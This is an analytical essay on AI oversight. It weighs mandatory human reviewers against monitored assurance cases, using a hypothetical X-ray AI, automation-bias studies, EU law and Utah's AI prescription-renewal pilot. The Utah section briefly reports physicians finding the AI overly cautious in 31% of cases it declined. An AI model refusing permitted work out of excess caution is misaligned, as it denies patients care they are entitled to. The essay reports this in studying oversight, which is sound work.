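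Railway safety cases had problems similar to Nimrod's. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases after Piper Alpha, later investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash and heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write theirs and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. The hypothetical hospital group would run the same risk if it let the AI's supplier write its case, because its radiographers would know before the supplier that request forms often fail to mention a pacemaker.

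### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the trouble lies partly in the method. She argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and other papers that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence in favour and overlook evidence against, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A regulator who receives a document written from that point of view may come to share it. The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" fits her description.

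Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that the bias is real but says that rigorous challenge by the regulator is meant to counter it, and that Leveson pays too little attention to this. He also finds no support for her claim that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore regime, so he is defending his own work, but he is right that the accident claim needs a source. Regulatory challenge counters the bias only where the regulator is strong. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this dependence on regulatory culture as a separate criticism of safety cases.

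In Hawkins's method, the authors challenge their own argument before independent reviewers do. They stop after each level, look for reasons why it might be wrong, and deal with them before going on. This should catch problems while the design can still change, but Hawkins illustrates the method only with his insulin pump example and does not test whether it reduces confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

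Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, questioned whether safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. In *NYTimes* (2014), a message to a mailing list on system safety, he asked why the same bias does not affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturers. The comparison looks less reassuring since two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 and a congressional inquiry found that some Boeing employees with this role had not told the regulator about safety concerns. Confirmation bias therefore seems to be a risk wherever people assess a product they want to succeed. This is a good reason to pay someone to look for defeaters and to judge that person by how many serious ones they find, though it is not a decisive objection to safety cases.

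### Evidence that safety cases reduce harm

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found little serious research into whether safety cases are worth their cost. All three work at York, where GSN began, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. The main study they found on effectiveness relies on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work. Reports of successful projects are detailed but anecdotal.

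Wilkinson points to a 2003 review of the British offshore regime by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that writing a safety case improves how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed though generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the expense. The findings reflect the perceptions of people in the industry and do not measure how many accidents the cases prevented.

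Better research would be hard to do because major accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and no manager will pay to approve the same system twice by different methods. Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, since the same money could pay for more testing or stricter fixed rules. They recommend studying how a safety case changes what engineers do.

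Researchers could run smaller experiments. For example, they could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about an X-ray reader, with a structured argument for only one group, and hide the same five flaws in both sets. If the group with the argument found more flaws in the same time, that would support the use of safety cases, though it would not prove that fewer patients came to harm. For now, support for safety cases rests on plausible reasoning and professional opinion, and many other safety practices have no better support.

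### The regulator's position

Nearly everyone in this debate relies on a capable regulator, yet the regulator starts at a disadvantage because most of the evidence comes from the applicant. The hypothetical hospital group chose the test films, appointed the panel and counted the errors. An authority could rely less on the applicant by keeping its own set of films that neither the group nor the supplier has seen, and running the AI on them. The EU's AI Act provides for something similar. Locherer and colleagues explain that when an outside assessor examines a high-risk system, it may get access to the data and the model, call for further evidence, and require retraining if the system falls short.

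These powers are useful only if the authority has people who can use them. Locherer and colleagues cite a possible shortage of assessors for AI safety components in Europe, and note that assessors do not yet have an accepted, systematic way to evaluate such components. Wilkinson thought that offshore regulators in Britain and Australia had rather higher status and salaries than their American counterparts, at least in the past, and that this was part of the reason those regimes worked. For the hypothetical reader, a radiologist would need about 17 hours to re-read 500 of the panel's films at two minutes each, and reviewing the software would take additional time.

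AI could make the shortage of reviewers worse. Lee and colleagues report that language models can already draft the structure of a safety case, though without human review they struggle to be accurate and provide traceable evidence. If applicants can produce 800 pages in an hour, reviewers will fall further behind. An authority could limit the length of the main argument and refuse any case whose named owner cannot explain it in person.

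Commercial secrecy also makes review harder. A supplier has fair reasons to keep its weights and training data from competitors, but it can still show them to an assessor under a duty of confidence. The claims, thresholds, test results and accepted doubts are much less sensitive, and the authority should normally publish them so that outside experts can challenge them and other hospitals can learn from them. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of verified cases, which would let oversight bodies compare systems.

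Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without corruption. Assessors may hope for more work from the applicant, or they may have spent so long with its engineers that they share their assumptions. QinetiQ was formally independent, but it approved reports it had not read. The authority could choose the assessor itself, even if the applicant pays, and change assessors every few years. It could also require the assessor to sign a list of remaining doubts, with a reason for accepting each one. An inquiry into a missed cancer could then establish who had known about the weakness in claim 5 and why they accepted it.

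## What human-in-the-loop rules require and how well reviewers catch errors

An authority that doubts its ability to judge an assurance case could instead require a person to approve every output. The EU's AI Act requires this for only one narrow use, though many people assume that European law already requires it for high-risk AI. Rules grouped under "human in the loop" require quite different things, and some would let the hypothetical hospital group clear its 4,000 films a month without a radiologist.

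### The AI Act, the GDPR and insurance denials

The best-known rule, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement or other evidence should lead them to reject it. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and none requires a person to approve each output. Having a radiologist who monitors the hypothetical X-ray reader and can switch it off could satisfy them.

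The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis from Poland published by In Principle, concludes that only this provision clearly requires a human in the loop. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the system's operator.

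The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. It sets no rule on how many outputs those people review. In Principle points out that the Act, read literally, never orders deployers to exercise oversight. It argues that the duty follows anyway, because deployers must obey the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a hospital could buy a system with a stop button and assign nobody to press it.

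Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is titled *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Where consent or a contract is the basis, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result, so a human may become involved only after the decision is made and only if the person asks.

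Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". A clerk who clicks "approve" on every recommendation takes part in the decision, but the British version of the law tries not to count such token participation. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. The EU may still change its own wording. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft by member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

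Article 22 could affect the hypothetical hospital group more than Article 14 does. A normal report may end the search for a patient's illness, which is arguably a significant effect. If Article 22 applied, the GDPR's stricter terms for health data would require the group to have either each patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Some American states have stricter mandates for health insurance. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually since July 2026. These rules are rigid about refusals but leave insurers room to automate approvals. That makes sense, since a wrongful refusal is the error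 that hurts the patient. For the hypothetical X-ray reader, the dangerous error is reporting an abnormal film as normal, so an equivalent rule would require a radiologist to review the same 4,000 films that the group wants to clear automatically.

Even a strict rule requiring human review can be met without careful review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor's signature shows compliance with the rule, but measuring how many errors the doctor would have caught requires an experiment.

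### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

The experiment closest to the hypothetical case appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*. In 14 of the 60 cases, the AI had missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader detected 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

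The fixed order of the two rounds does not explain the drop, because any practice or memory from the first round should have helped in the second. Eye tracking showed that in these cases readers fixated on fewer points per second with the AI (0.44, down from 0.47) and spent slightly less time on each. These differences are small compared with the fall in detection, so the readers may have looked almost as hard but dismissed what they saw more readily.

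False alarms did not mislead them in the same way. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI marked something suspicious, readers correctly judged 39% healthy, up from 21% when reading alone. Readers can examine a visible mark and reject it, but they have nothing specific to question when the AI marks nothing. Suppose the hypothetical X-ray reader clears four diseased films a month and a radiologist checks every one. At the rates in this experiment, the radiologist would find about three of the four without seeing the AI's verdict, but only one or two after seeing it. These rates come from only ten readers of mammograms and may not hold for chest films, but the drop in detection is worrying.

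In another experiment, conducted in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

An earlier, much-cited study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), bears on the question of experience. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

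| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half their ratings wrong after a bad suggestion. The study overstates what would happen in a clinic in one respect, because it has no unaided readings for comparison and some of those 12 films may have been hard anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and the figures do not transfer directly to practice. The 2026 experiment avoids both problems by using a real product and comparing each reader with their own unaided performance.

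Programmers also miss errors in AI output. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six small programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the six, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%), but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. An authority therefore gets little assurance from a reviewer's statement that the output looked fine, or from a rule that requires only familiarity with AI.

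Nearly all of these studies took place in laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes empirical research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial verification tasks. Participants in a test may try harder than they would in their normal work, or they may care less because their mistakes won't harm a patient. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

### When a human and an AI do better together

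The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that results measured in different ways, such as accuracy and error, could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone.

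The average conceals a sharp split. Where humans were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the human alone. Where the AI was better, adding the human produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for both:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
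| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also judge well when to overrule the machine. Reviewers who spot fake reviews little better than chance therefore have no sound basis for overruling the machine on them.

The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked small samples of the agents' work, so some data-extraction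 errors may remain. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found the same pattern, which makes it hard to attribute the result to older AI.

These averages can mislead when the reviewer's job is safety. Suppose a radiologist checks the 4,000 films that the hypothetical AI clears, finds two of the four diseased ones, and recalls 50 healthy patients for another scan. Wrong decisions rise from four to 52, so a simple accuracy score would fall, but most patients would probably accept 50 extra scans to find two serious diseases. A meta-analysis that mixes all kinds of errors cannot show whether reviewers catch the rare, serious ones.

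Reviewers do well when they can check the AI's answer against separate evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed debt cases in which the defendant had not responded, using an AI that cited the documents behind its answers. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors on the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off, which a reviewer can check by opening the cited page and comparing two numbers. Reviewers can't do the same when an AI reports that a chest X-ray is normal, because there is no specific finding for it to cite.

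In a 2025 experiment with mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, radiologists also distinguished the two groups better with AI than without it, according to *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. This is compatible with the drop from 71% to 39%, because an AI that is usually right improves a radiologist's average performance but worsens it in the cases the AI gets wrong. A law that requires a human reviewer as a safeguard depends on how the reviewer performs when the AI is wrong.

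### Why errors get past reviewers

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more disease as it becomes less common. About 0.4% of women in North American breast screening have cancer, while only 0.1% of the films that the hypothetical X-ray reader clears show serious disease. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each cleared film would work for an average of 33 hours between diseased ones.

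People also anchor on the AI's output, starting from its answer and adjusting too little. This can happen even when the AI gives no explicit recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) on pretrial decisions, in which a risk score widened the racial gap in participants' decisions in some conditions.

Review time also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairing the defect, so the comparison does not prove that slower reading finds more defects. But for many systems, reviewers cannot spend five minutes on each output. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, criticised the draft of Article 14, arguing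 that many AI systems produce too much for people to evaluate, that samples may contain none of the rare harmful outputs, and that people may react too slowly to prevent the harm.

A reviewer may also have no independent information. An insurance doctor who sees only the software's summary of a patient's record cannot notice what the summary left out. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that if a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns doctors cannot see, the doctors cannot verify those patterns. Radiologists checking the hypothetical AI are better placed, since they have the film itself and often the patient's earlier films. They lack only a reason to suspect one particular film more than the other 999.

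### The Uber test driver

The fatal Uber test crash of March 2018 shows what happens when a supervisor must also react quickly. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, the safety driver was looking down at her phone until about one second before the impact. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres in a second, so braking then could achieve very little. Uber had not designed the software to alert her when an emergency required braking. Some months earlier, it had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

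The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for failing to guard against complacency in its drivers. Htin describes her behaviour as vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to notice anomalies during long periods of passive monitoring. An attentive driver might well have stopped in time. Uber's driver-facing cameras could have shown whether its drivers were watching the road.

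A radiologist reading films does not have to react within a second, so the hypothetical hospital group would avoid the most serious part of Uber's problem. Its radiologists would still face the boredom of checking thousands of correct results.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 article. He argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, for the reasons above, and that the policies legitimise systems governments should not be using at all by creating an appearance of control. An agency facing complaints about an unreliable risk score can reply that a human always makes the final decision. The official who followed the score then takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

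Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to reject the plan.

Writing from the engineering side, Cockburn (2026) similarly complains in *Accountability Is A Design Property* that organisations use the human in the loop to "launder accountability". He proposes testing whether the person could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". If the reports are right, the Cigna doctors had the authority and competence to change the outcome but not the time.

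The first half of Green's argument has good experimental support, though the bird classifiers show that it is too sweeping for tasks where people are better than the machine. The second half is a political claim that no laboratory study can test. A promise of human review could plausibly make a bad system easier to adopt, but without that promise some agencies might adopt the same system with no review. Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain a circumstance that no database records, and needs a person with the authority to take it into account. Green's demand for evidence still holds despite these objections, because a useful reviewer should be able to pass a test.

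### Ways to make review work

The most obvious remedy for anchoring is a blind first reading, in which the reviewer records an answer before seeing the machine's. Htin suggests that judges could write down their reasons before they see a risk score. In a 2025 radiography experiment, participants gave their own diagnosis first and could then revise it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with students losing 9.6 points. These losses are much smaller than the 32 points in the mammography experiment, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to prove that answering first reduced the loss.

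*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared showing doctors an AI's answer before and after they gave their own. The 70 doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did better by 8.9 points.

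This is weak evidence against blind reading because the AI alone averaged 87%, so anchoring on it usually made sense. The trial did not test what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when a blind reading should help. Unexpectedly, when the AI was given the doctor's answer first, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it worked first. A blind reading therefore requires that neither the doctor nor the AI has the other's answer beforehand. At two minutes each, blind readings of the 4,000 cleared films would take the hypothetical group's radiologists 133 hours a month, which is all the time the AI was meant to save.

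*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light set jointly by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light gives reviewers independent information that they usually lack, but it would fail on errors that all the models share, and a green light in such a case might do more harm than no light.

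Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that spelled out an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. The interface would have looked successful if it had been judged only on speed and user satisfaction.

Seeding known errors among the cases compensates for the rarity of real ones. Airports insert fictitious images of weapons into baggage scans so that screeners see threats more often and supervisors can measure how many they find. If the hypothetical group required a radiologist to check the 4,000 cleared films, it could add 36 with known disease each month, raising the share of diseased films from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. After three months and 108 planted films, a detection rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about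 nine percentage points either way. The planted films should include some that an AI has wrongly cleared before, because using only textbook tumours would overstate how well reviewers catch an AI's errors.

The evidence for seeding in AI review is indirect. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of silent defects in their first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing their results. Practice may explain part of this improvement, since the study had no group without feedback. Alertness also faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These samples are small, but an annual test would probably do little to keep a reviewer alert in an ordinary week.

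The evidence is weakest for workload limits, though the case for them is common sense. The experiments suggest that careful review takes longer, but they do not show how many films per hour a radiologist can safely review. A hospital could start with the pace at which its own radiologists find most of the seeded errors, and lower the limit if their detection rate falls late in a shift. Without a limit, a short-staffed hospital could cut the time per film from two minutes to 20 seconds and still comply with a mandate to review every output.

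An organisation can also change which outputs people review. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where humans and AI handled separate parts of a task, although that comparison cannot show cause and effect. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. If software sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about, reviewers will not see the mistakes it makes with confidence.

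Regulators could require proof that these oversight measures work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether overseers are effective. The hypothetical group would pass a checklist by naming a trained radiologist and showing the inspector a stop button, but in an experiment it would have to report how many of the planted films that radiologist found.

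## Choosing between a mandatory reviewer and a monitored case

An authority deciding on the hypothetical X-ray reader could require a radiologist to approve every film the AI clears, or it could accept an assurance case under which the AI clears 4,000 films a month and radiologists re-read 400 of them. It has to compare the two options because reviewers miss many of an AI's errors, and so does re-reading only a tenth of the films.

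### The case for a mandatory reviewer

A mandate is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to confirm that a radiologist signed every report. It also applies from the first day, before anyone has agreed on a threshold.

A mandatory reviewer offers some protection against errors that nobody has thought to measure. The hypothetical group's indicators count critical findings on a list. A radiologist might also notice that a film belongs to a different patient, or that healing rib fractures suggest someone has been hitting the patient. If the AI missed both, the indicators would not change. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar argument in April against an AI that renews prescriptions. The board wrote that each renewal requires a clinician to check for side effects and adjust the dose, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months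 or years.

Some decisions also call for more than an accurate result. Someone refused a benefit may want a hearing and a reason, and a low error rate across all applicants gives that person neither. This argument is weaker for a chest X-ray, since patients have no special knowledge of what their films show.

Finally, a radiologist who can see the film does not have to trust the developer's tests. As long as regulators are short of assessors, this is probably the best reason to prefer a mandatory reviewer. But this only works if the reviewer has no stake in the answer, and a mandate may allow the company to employ the reviewers itself.

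### The case for a monitored assurance case

A hospital can comply with a reviewer mandate for years without learning what share of errors its reviewers catch, and experiments suggest that share can be well under half. If the hospital relies on an assurance case instead, it has to measure its miss rate, because it can't make the case without that figure.

For many systems, nobody could review every output. A car's software adjusts the steering many times a second, and a bank's fraud detector must accept or block a payment while the customer waits. Where review is possible, the work grows with the number of outputs. If the hypothetical reader cleared 40,000 films a month instead of 4,000, about nine full-time radiologists would be needed to approve them at two minutes each. Re-reading 400 films would still reveal a decline as quickly as before, although ten times as many patients would be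 affected in the meantime.

An assurance case can also place responsibility on the people who control the system. Htin argues that a regulator who orders people to do what they cannot reliably do is in effect ordering them to fail. Htin would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, a principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. For AI this is often the developer, who can build in warnings once so that customers don't each have to check a system they cannot understand. Htin still wants people involved, but with training in how the system fails and displays that show when it is uncertain.

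Some financial regulators hold a similar view. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a 2026 article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulation internationally) consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They think firms should instead allocate responsibility for the whole process, as they did before adopting AI. These are opinions, not new rules, and they suit banking better than medicine because a bank can usually repay a customer it has overcharged, and British banks already have senior managers whom the regulator can hold accountable.

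### Counting the missed patients

Suppose the hypothetical reader misses serious disease in 4 of the 4,000 films it clears each month, the claimed rate, until a change in the scanners raises this to 20. If radiologists must approve every film and catch 30% of the misses, 14 patients a month will then wrongly receive a normal report. If they catch 80%, 4 will. These errors will continue until someone notices that the AI has become worse.

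Under monitoring, radiologists re-read a random 400 of the cleared films and find about two of the 20 misses, so 18 patients a month receive a wrong report. The alarm is set at two misses and takes an average of 1.7 months to go off. If automatic clearing stops then, about 30 patients will have received a wrong report.

A mandatory reviewer who catches 30% of misses would let 30 missed patients through in 2.1 months (30 ÷ 14), and one who catches 80% would do so in 7.5 months (30 ÷ 4). On this simple calculation, monitoring does less harm if the decline would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 2.1 months with the first reviewer, or 7.5 months with the second.

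The calculation overstates the benefit of monitoring, because the radiologists who take over after the alarm also miss things. Suppose they catch 80% of the cases the AI would have missed, since they no longer see its verdict. Four patients a month would still receive a wrong report until the supplier repaired the AI. The crossover with a reviewer who catches 30% moves only slightly, from 2.1 months to 2.3. If the reviewer also catches 80%, there is no crossover, because both arrangements would miss four patients a month after the alarm and monitoring would never make up for the patients it missed before it.

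Reviewers also help while the AI is working properly. In a normal month, 3.6 patients would receive a wrong report under monitoring, compared with 2.8 under a mandate with the weaker reviewers and 0.8 with the stronger ones. The weaker reviewers would prevent less than one wrong report a month. If they failed to notice one decline for six months, the extra harm would cancel the benefit of nearly four years of normal operation.

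A hospital could combine the two approaches by counting the reports its mandatory reviewers correct. Reviewers who catch 80% of misses would correct about three reports in a normal month and 16 a month after the decline. An alarm set at seven corrections would almost certainly go off within a month. Reviewers who catch 30% would correct about one report in a normal month and six a month after the decline, and an alarm set at four would take 1.2 months on average to go off. Both would give fewer false alarms than the two-miss rule.

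| Hypothetical arrangement | Films read a month | Wrong reports in a normal month | Wrong reports in a month after the decline | Average time to alarm | Wrong reports before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every film, catching 30% | 4,000 | 2.8 | 14 | No alarm | 14 for each month unnoticed |
| Approve every film, catching 80% | 4,000 | 0.8 | 4 | No alarm | 4 for each month unnoticed |
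| Re-read 10%, alarm at two misses | 400 | 3.6 | 18 | 1.7 months | 30 |
| Approve every film and count corrections, catching 30% | 4,000 | 2.8 | 14 | 1.2 months | 17 |
| Approve every film and count corrections, catching 80% | 4,000 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 month | 4 |

A monitored reviewer is the safest option at either catch rate, but it takes 133 hours of reading a month, compared with 13 for monitoring alone. In normal months, the additional 120 hours would prevent 2.8 wrong reports if reviewers catch 80% of misses, or one for every 43 hours. If they catch 30%, preventing one wrong report would take 150 hours. A hospital short of radiologists might do more good by using the additional hours to read the films that the AI did not clear, where disease is much more common.

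### The assumptions that decide the result

The most important assumption is that the re-readers find every miss in their sample, as the figure of 1.7 months requires. If they found 80%, the alarm would take 2.1 months and about 39 patients would receive a wrong report. If they found only 30%, it would take more than eight months and about 160 patients would be affected. At 30%, monitoring would beat the weaker reviewers only if those reviewers failed to notice the decline for about a year.

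It would be inconsistent to assume that radiologists are careless when they approve films and perfect when they re-read them. But the group can make re-reading more reliable than routine approval. It could mix the 400 films, unmarked, into the 6,000 that radiologists read anyway, so that the radiologists don't know which ones the AI has cleared.

A mandate looks better when the likely decline in performance is small. If the miss rate doubled to eight a month, the two-miss alarm would take more than five months to go off, and about 38 patients would receive a wrong report by then. With mandatory review, it would take nearly seven months for that many patients to receive one if reviewers caught 30% of the misses, and almost two years if they caught 80%.

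These figures also treat every wrong report as final, which understates the benefit of monitoring. After an alarm, the group can re-read the unchecked films cleared since the decline began. Re-reading these roughly 6,000 films would take 200 hours. If radiologists found 80% of the misses, they could recall 24 of the 30 patients, though some weeks late. Under a mandate in which nobody counts corrections, the group would not know it had patients to recall.

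### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a design that starts with a mandatory reviewer and gradually shifts to monitoring, much as California removes the safety driver from self-driving cars in stages. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has interviewed patients who need a prescription renewed and recommended whether to renew it. The AI covers about 190 common drugs, but it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

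The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three stages of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

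The first stage in the agreement covers 250 patients across the whole programme, not 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, as some news reports said. This makes it a much weaker test, because it averages little more than one patient per drug. Even if physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not set a figure that the AI must reach before the next stage.

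Results for the first five months look fairly good. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Where the physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

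These figures may overstate how well the AI did. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the AI's recommendation without first reaching their own decision, so they may have anchored on it. A second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, which could only raise the agreement rate.

Even taken at face value, the figures mean that neither physician accepted about 30 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended. In the first stage, a physician can stop all 30, but reviewing only a 10% sample would let about 27 through. Most would probably do little harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported in the early months as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, about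 three months after launch.

The medical board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that a physician still reviewed every renewal. This is a good defence of the first stage, but it does not show whether the later stages are safe. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

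The state's better argument compares the AI with ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that busy clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. But the memorandum concedes that full medical records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and adding screening questions for blood thinners.

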